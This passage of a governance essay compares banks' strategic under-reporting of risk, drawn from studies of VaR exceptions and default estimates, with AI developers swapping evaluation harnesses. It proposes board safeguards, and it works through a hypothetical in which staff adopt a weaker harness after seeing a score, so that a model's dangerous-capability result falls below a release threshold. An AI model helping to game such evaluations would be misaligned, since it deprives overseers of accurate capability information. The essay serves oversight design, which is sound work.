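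For trading risk, the incentive came from the formula for capital requirements. Under the international rules in force for most of the 2000s, a bank's requirement was its ten-day VaR at the 99% level times a multiplier. The multiplier depended on how many days in the past year the bank's losses had exceeded its daily VaR, which supervisors call exceptions. It was 3 for four or fewer exceptions and rose to 4 for ten or more.

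Suppose a bank's true ten-day VaR is $100 million, so it should hold $300 million of capital. If it reports $50 million, it holds only $150 million, or $200 million at the highest multiplier. Understating VaR by more than a quarter lowers the bank's capital requirement even after the full penalty, unless the supervisor rejects the risk model.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted exceptions at 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. Their main sample covers 497 quarterly observations between 2002 and 2013. Counting exceptions separates understatement from risk-taking, because a bank with riskier positions should report a higher VaR, but its losses shouldn't exceed that VaR more often. At the 99% level, a quarter of 63 trading days should produce an average of 0.63 exceptions, regardless of the bank's positions.

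The average was 0.54, close to that benchmark, but the rate varied widely over time. Banks averaged 0.09 exceptions per quarter from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 during the crisis years of 2007 to 2009. A bank whose equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. This estimate accounts for lasting differences between banks and for market conditions that affected all of them.

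A crisis could both reduce a bank's equity and make its risk model fail, without anyone misstating the figures. To test this explanation, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the line between four and five exceptions, where extra scrutiny begins. A bank just over the line already bears much of the burden of that scrutiny, so it has less to lose from further exceptions. Such banks had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it. A risk model's quality is unlikely to change abruptly at a regulatory line, although a bank that has just had its fifth exception may also hold positions its model handles badly.

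In the study, reported VaR also responded less to recent market volatility when banks' equity was low, which suggests that they lowered the figure by using their discretion over volatility estimates. JPMorgan's spreadsheet error in 2012 also understated volatility, though apparently by accident.

Lending offers a cleaner comparison because two banks can estimate the same company's default risk at the same time. From 2007, large German banks moved their loans in stages to a system in which their own estimates of default risk determined how much capital they needed. A company might therefore have loans from two banks, with the estimate affecting the lender's required capital for only one of them. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that estimates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital. Yet losses on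 those loans were similar or higher. Interest rates were also similar or higher, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk.

By the study's rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Yet banks' estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly when their loans moved to the new system, so an official who checked only those loans on the day of the switch would have found little wrong. The understatement was worse for new loans. In 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated actual default rates by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before it.

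*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) found a similar pattern in large American loans made jointly by several banks. It compared 15 banks' estimates for 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013, measuring each bank against the median estimate for the same loan. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it. A bank whose main capital ratio was one percentage point lower gave default estimates 0.07 percentage points lower, about a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7%.

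These deviations measure disagreement between banks, not error. A bank with little capital may be more optimistic, but the pattern persisted when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time. It was also stronger for loans to private companies, where there is less public information to contradict an estimate. Estimates from banks with less capital also explained less of the interest rates those banks charged, as though they priced loans using information they had left out of the figures for regulators.

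These three studies are about estimates and address changes of method only indirectly. *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) examines such changes directly. Sizova collected reported revisions of risk models at 17 banks from 2002 to 2019 and sorted them, where she could, by whether they would raise or lower capital requirements. The more often a bank had understated its risk, the less likely it was to report switching to a model that would raise its requirements. One would hope for the opposite, since repeated exceptions are a sign that a bank's risk estimates are too low. The study is a working paper based on banks' disclosures, so it misses any changes they did not disclose.

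This evidence and the pattern that Niepmann and Stebunovs found in European stress tests make it hard to treat the three banks as isolated cases. At many banks, in several countries and on several measures, reported risk tended to favour lower capital requirements. None of the studies covers what directors knew, and some boards may have understood that the figures were generous.

### What the bank studies do not show about AI developers

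AI developers also have reasons to prefer some results to others, but nobody has measured how this affects results across many developers. A comparable study would need repeated results from many companies, and only a few develop the most capable AI models.

It would also need outcomes to compare with the results. A bank learns within a day whether its losses exceeded its VaR and within a year whether a borrower defaulted. If an evaluation indicates that an AI model can't help someone build a weapon, years without an attack do little to confirm that result, because safeguards, luck or a lack of interested criminals could also explain the absence of attacks. Understatement could therefore last longer at an AI developer than at a bank.

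The direction of the bias is also less certain for an AI developer than for a bank. A bank almost always gains from a lower risk figure, while an AI developer wants high scores on tests that customers admire and may want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra's result from the more favourable harness because high scores on the first kind of test appeal to customers. Since both kinds of test measure some of the same skills, directors could compare the harness a company uses for marketing with the one it uses for safety decisions, and ask for an explanation if the marketing harness is stronger.

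### Eight safeguards and five cases

In the table below, "yes" means a safeguard would probably have given directors, or someone else able to stop the change, information or power they lacked. It doesn't mean they would have used it. These ratings are judgements, and the public record has too little detail to make some of them with confidence.

| Safeguard | JPMorgan | Silicon Valley Bank | Credit Suisse | Anthropic | OpenAI |
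|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel run | Yes | Yes | Already had one | Yes | Does not apply |
| Restatement | Partly | Partly | Little | Partly | Does not apply |
| Resetting the limit | Yes | Yes | Little | Partly | Does not apply |
| Materiality threshold | Yes | Probably | Partly | Unknown | Only if every skipped review counts |
| Independent validation with power to refuse | Partly | Yes | Little | Partly | Little |
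| Change log sent to the board | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Direct line from validators to directors | Partly | Partly | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Protected reporting by staff | Little | Partly | Partly | Little | Yes |

Running the old method alongside the new one would have helped most at JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank, where the old figure would have kept showing a breach. Anthropic could have run its five original tasks alongside the new tests. Credit Suisse kept calculating the severe scenario, but managers who saw both figures still let the client stay over its limit.

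A parallel run also doesn't remove the motive for choosing a flattering method. US banks preparing to use their own credit estimates had to go through a parallel run during which the old capital rules still applied. Plosser and Santos point out that these banks already had an incentive to choose methods that would produce a favourable figure later. A comparison limited to existing cases can also miss a bias that enters with new ones, as with the German loans. Staff should therefore continue the comparison for some time after the switch and include new cases.

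Restating earlier figures under the new method would have shown JPMorgan's directors that risk was rising, but not that the office was still over its old limit. Anthropic could have run its new tests on the previous AI model in 2024, which would have let directors see progress on one scale.

Resetting the limit does more, because it weakens the motive for choosing a method that shows less risk. If JPMorgan had cut the limit in proportion, the breach would have continued, and managers would have had less reason to hurry the approval. The board could still have raised the limit if it decided the old method was too cautious, but someone would have had to request the increase. Resetting a limit works only if the people it restrains cannot raise it again. At Credit Suisse, the client was over its limit under either scenario, and managers later doubled the limit themselves.

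The effect was 50% at JPMorgan and about 46% at Credit Suisse, far above any sensible materiality threshold. A threshold based on size alone would be less reliable at Silicon Valley Bank, where the effect is unknown. It would be better to also treat a change as material whenever it ends a breach or moves a result across a capability threshold, however small the movement. The size threshold would still be necessary, because this second rule would not have covered Credit Suisse's change, which left the breach in place.

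Independent validators need to be able to withdraw an approval as well as refuse one. If JPMorgan's conditional approval had lapsed when the office failed to meet the conditions, the bank would have had to return to the old figure. At Silicon Valley Bank, a validator with real authority could have asked for evidence that recent deposits would stay for years. Credit Suisse's credit risk managers were independent of the business but still agreed to its proposal. At OpenAI, people allegedly bypassed the reviewers or tried to, and reviewers cannot refuse a request they never receive.

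JPMorgan could easily have produced a change log for the board, with one line stating that a new risk model would cut the office's VaR by 44% and that its limit would stay the same. Credit Suisse could easily have left its change out of such a log, because staff had altered a scenario for one client and might not have considered that a new method. The log would therefore have to cover exceptions for single clients and, at an AI developer, for single releases. Silicon Valley Bank's Risk Committee may already have known of the bank's plan, but a log sent to every director would have reached the rest of the board too.

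The Credit Suisse case is the best argument for giving validators a direct line to directors. The bank's credit risk managers had the severe figures all along, but their warnings reached only committees below the board. A yearly private meeting would have been too infrequent, because Archegos defaulted seven months after the change. The managers needed the right to report a breach to directors themselves once it had lasted for, say, 30 days. At OpenAI, a director could have asked the company's lawyers what they had advised about GPT-4 Turbo instead of relying on a secondhand account. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for most of 2022, so a named deputy would have had to use the direct line.

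Protected reporting depends on someone inside the organization disagreeing. Former employees of Silicon Valley Bank described such disagreement to the press, and Microsoft corrected its account of the test in India after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. At JPMorgan, the people best placed to object mostly wanted the lower figure. A Senate report passage reprinted by Common Dreams (2013) describes risk staff joining traders and analysts in attacking the bank's risk measures. Protected reporting therefore can't replace routine notice of every material change.

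### Objections

Boards already receive too much paper. According to Behn and colleagues, many banks have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, all of which need constant adjustment. If staff sent directors every adjustment, directors would miss the few important ones. The board therefore has to rely mainly on the materiality threshold to select the changes it sees, with a full log available to any director who asks. Some harmful changes will fall below the threshold, and a periodic check of their combined effect would catch only some of them.

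A developer could also object that extra steps slow improvements to its tests, as Anthropic did when it stopped asking its board to approve them in advance. But a notice need not delay anything, and staff can often run the old test while already using the new one. The extra run can be cheap for a large developer, since each of ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort cost less than $30,000.

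Other comparisons take much more work. An experiment that measures how much an AI model helps people in a laboratory takes months and new participants, so repeating it under the old design may be unreasonable. An old test can also stop being informative because every new AI model gets nearly full marks. In these cases staff can tell the board that the new result has no earlier figure to compare it with, and leave a gap in the chart, since a line joining results from two different tests would be more misleading.

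Most directors can't judge whether a harness is realistic or a volatility estimate is sound, but they can understand four figures in a table and ask whether the old threshold has been crossed. That covers many of the questions that went unasked at the banks. For other problems, such as the quirk in METR's formula that let better results lower a time horizon, a board needs an adviser whom management did not choose. JPMorgan's directors hired their own expert only after the losses. However, directors who can't follow an adviser's argument may approve whatever the adviser recommends.

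The cases most strongly support the objection that disclosure changes nothing. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew about the change in advance and recorded no concern, and Credit Suisse's managers had both figures.

Disclosure is more useful when a decision depends on it. A company could require managers to keep applying the old method to its limits and thresholds until the board accepts the new one. A breach under the old method would then remain a breach if nobody told the directors or if they did nothing. Under this rule, JPMorgan's managers would have had to go to the board or make the traders sell. The rule would not have helped at Credit Suisse, where nobody enforced either version of the limit. It could also keep a faulty method in use for a few weeks, so the board would need a quick procedure for correcting obvious errors.

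### A board paper for a change of harness

In a hypothetical case, an AI developer tests whether its models can find and exploit security flaws. Under the board's capability threshold, any model that solves at least 40% of the tasks needs stronger safeguards before release. Staff have now adopted a harness that gives models less time and fewer tools, and they report that the new model scored 31%. The previous model scored 34%, so the danger seems to have fallen slightly, and it seems the release can go ahead.

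A useful paper would give the directors all four results.

| | Previous AI model | New AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Old harness | 34% | 46% |
| New harness | 23% | 31% |

The new model is more capable than its predecessor by either measure, scoring 12 percentage points higher on the old harness and 8 points higher on the new one, a relative increase of about 35% on each. It has crossed the board's threshold on the harness for which the board set that threshold.

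The paper should also estimate where the threshold belongs on the new scale. The previous model scored 34% on the old harness and 23% on the new one, which is 68% of its old score. The new model scored 46% and 31%, which is 67%. If this ratio holds in general, the old threshold of 40% corresponds to about 27% on the new harness, and the new model is above the threshold on both.

The assumption behind the 27% is very weak, because two AI models are far too few to establish a ratio. The two ratios could agree by chance, and a third model might not fit the pattern at all. Other conversions give similar answers. Subtracting the difference between the harnesses, which is 11 points for one model and 15 for the other, puts the threshold at 29% or 25%, and a straight line through the two pairs of scores gives 27% again. This agreement adds little support, because 40% lies exactly halfway between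 34% and 46%, so almost any simple rule fitted to those scores will give a figure near 27%.

A single ratio for converting scores between evaluation methods can be badly wrong. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's score on the Standard harness was 64% of its Provider Adapter score at maximum reasoning effort, but 18% at low effort. When staff remove a tool, a model that relies heavily on it will lose more than others.

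The scores are also uncertain because of chance. If the test has 100 independent tasks and each model tries each task once, the 95% interval is about 22% to 40% for the score of 31%, and about 36% to 56% for the score of 46%. With so few tasks, neither harness gives a conclusive result. With 400 tasks and the same score, the interval around 46% would narrow to about 41% to 51%, which is above the threshold. The paper should include these intervals, and the board should have decided beforehand how to handle an inconclusive result.

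The directors can decide on this release from the 46% alone. They need the ratio for the next AI model, if staff intend to test it only on the new harness. To improve the estimate, staff could run both harnesses on several older models, particularly any that score close to 40% on the old harness. They could also check which tasks account for the difference.

The rest of the paper can be short:

| Item | Entry |
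|---|---|
| What changed | 30 minutes for each task instead of 60, and no web search |
| Reason given | Closer to what an ordinary customer can use |
| When staff chose it | After they had seen the 46% |
| Validator's view | Reasonable for ordinary customers, but too weak a test of what a determined attacker could do |
| Effect on the threshold | 40% becomes about 27%, with low confidence |
| Recommendation | Treat the threshold as crossed, and keep the old harness for release decisions |

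The entry on timing is especially important because staff who chose the new harness before testing the model could not have known that it would bring this result below 40%. If they chose it afterwards, they might still have had a good reason, but the directors should ask for evidence of that reason dating from before the test.

The board could accept the recommendation, or adopt the new harness with a threshold of 27% or lower to allow for the uncertainty. It could also keep the 40% threshold for the new harness. At the same ratio, a model that scored up to about 59% on the old harness would then pass. Directors who choose this option should record in the minutes that they have loosened the threshold, because later reports will still give it as 40%.
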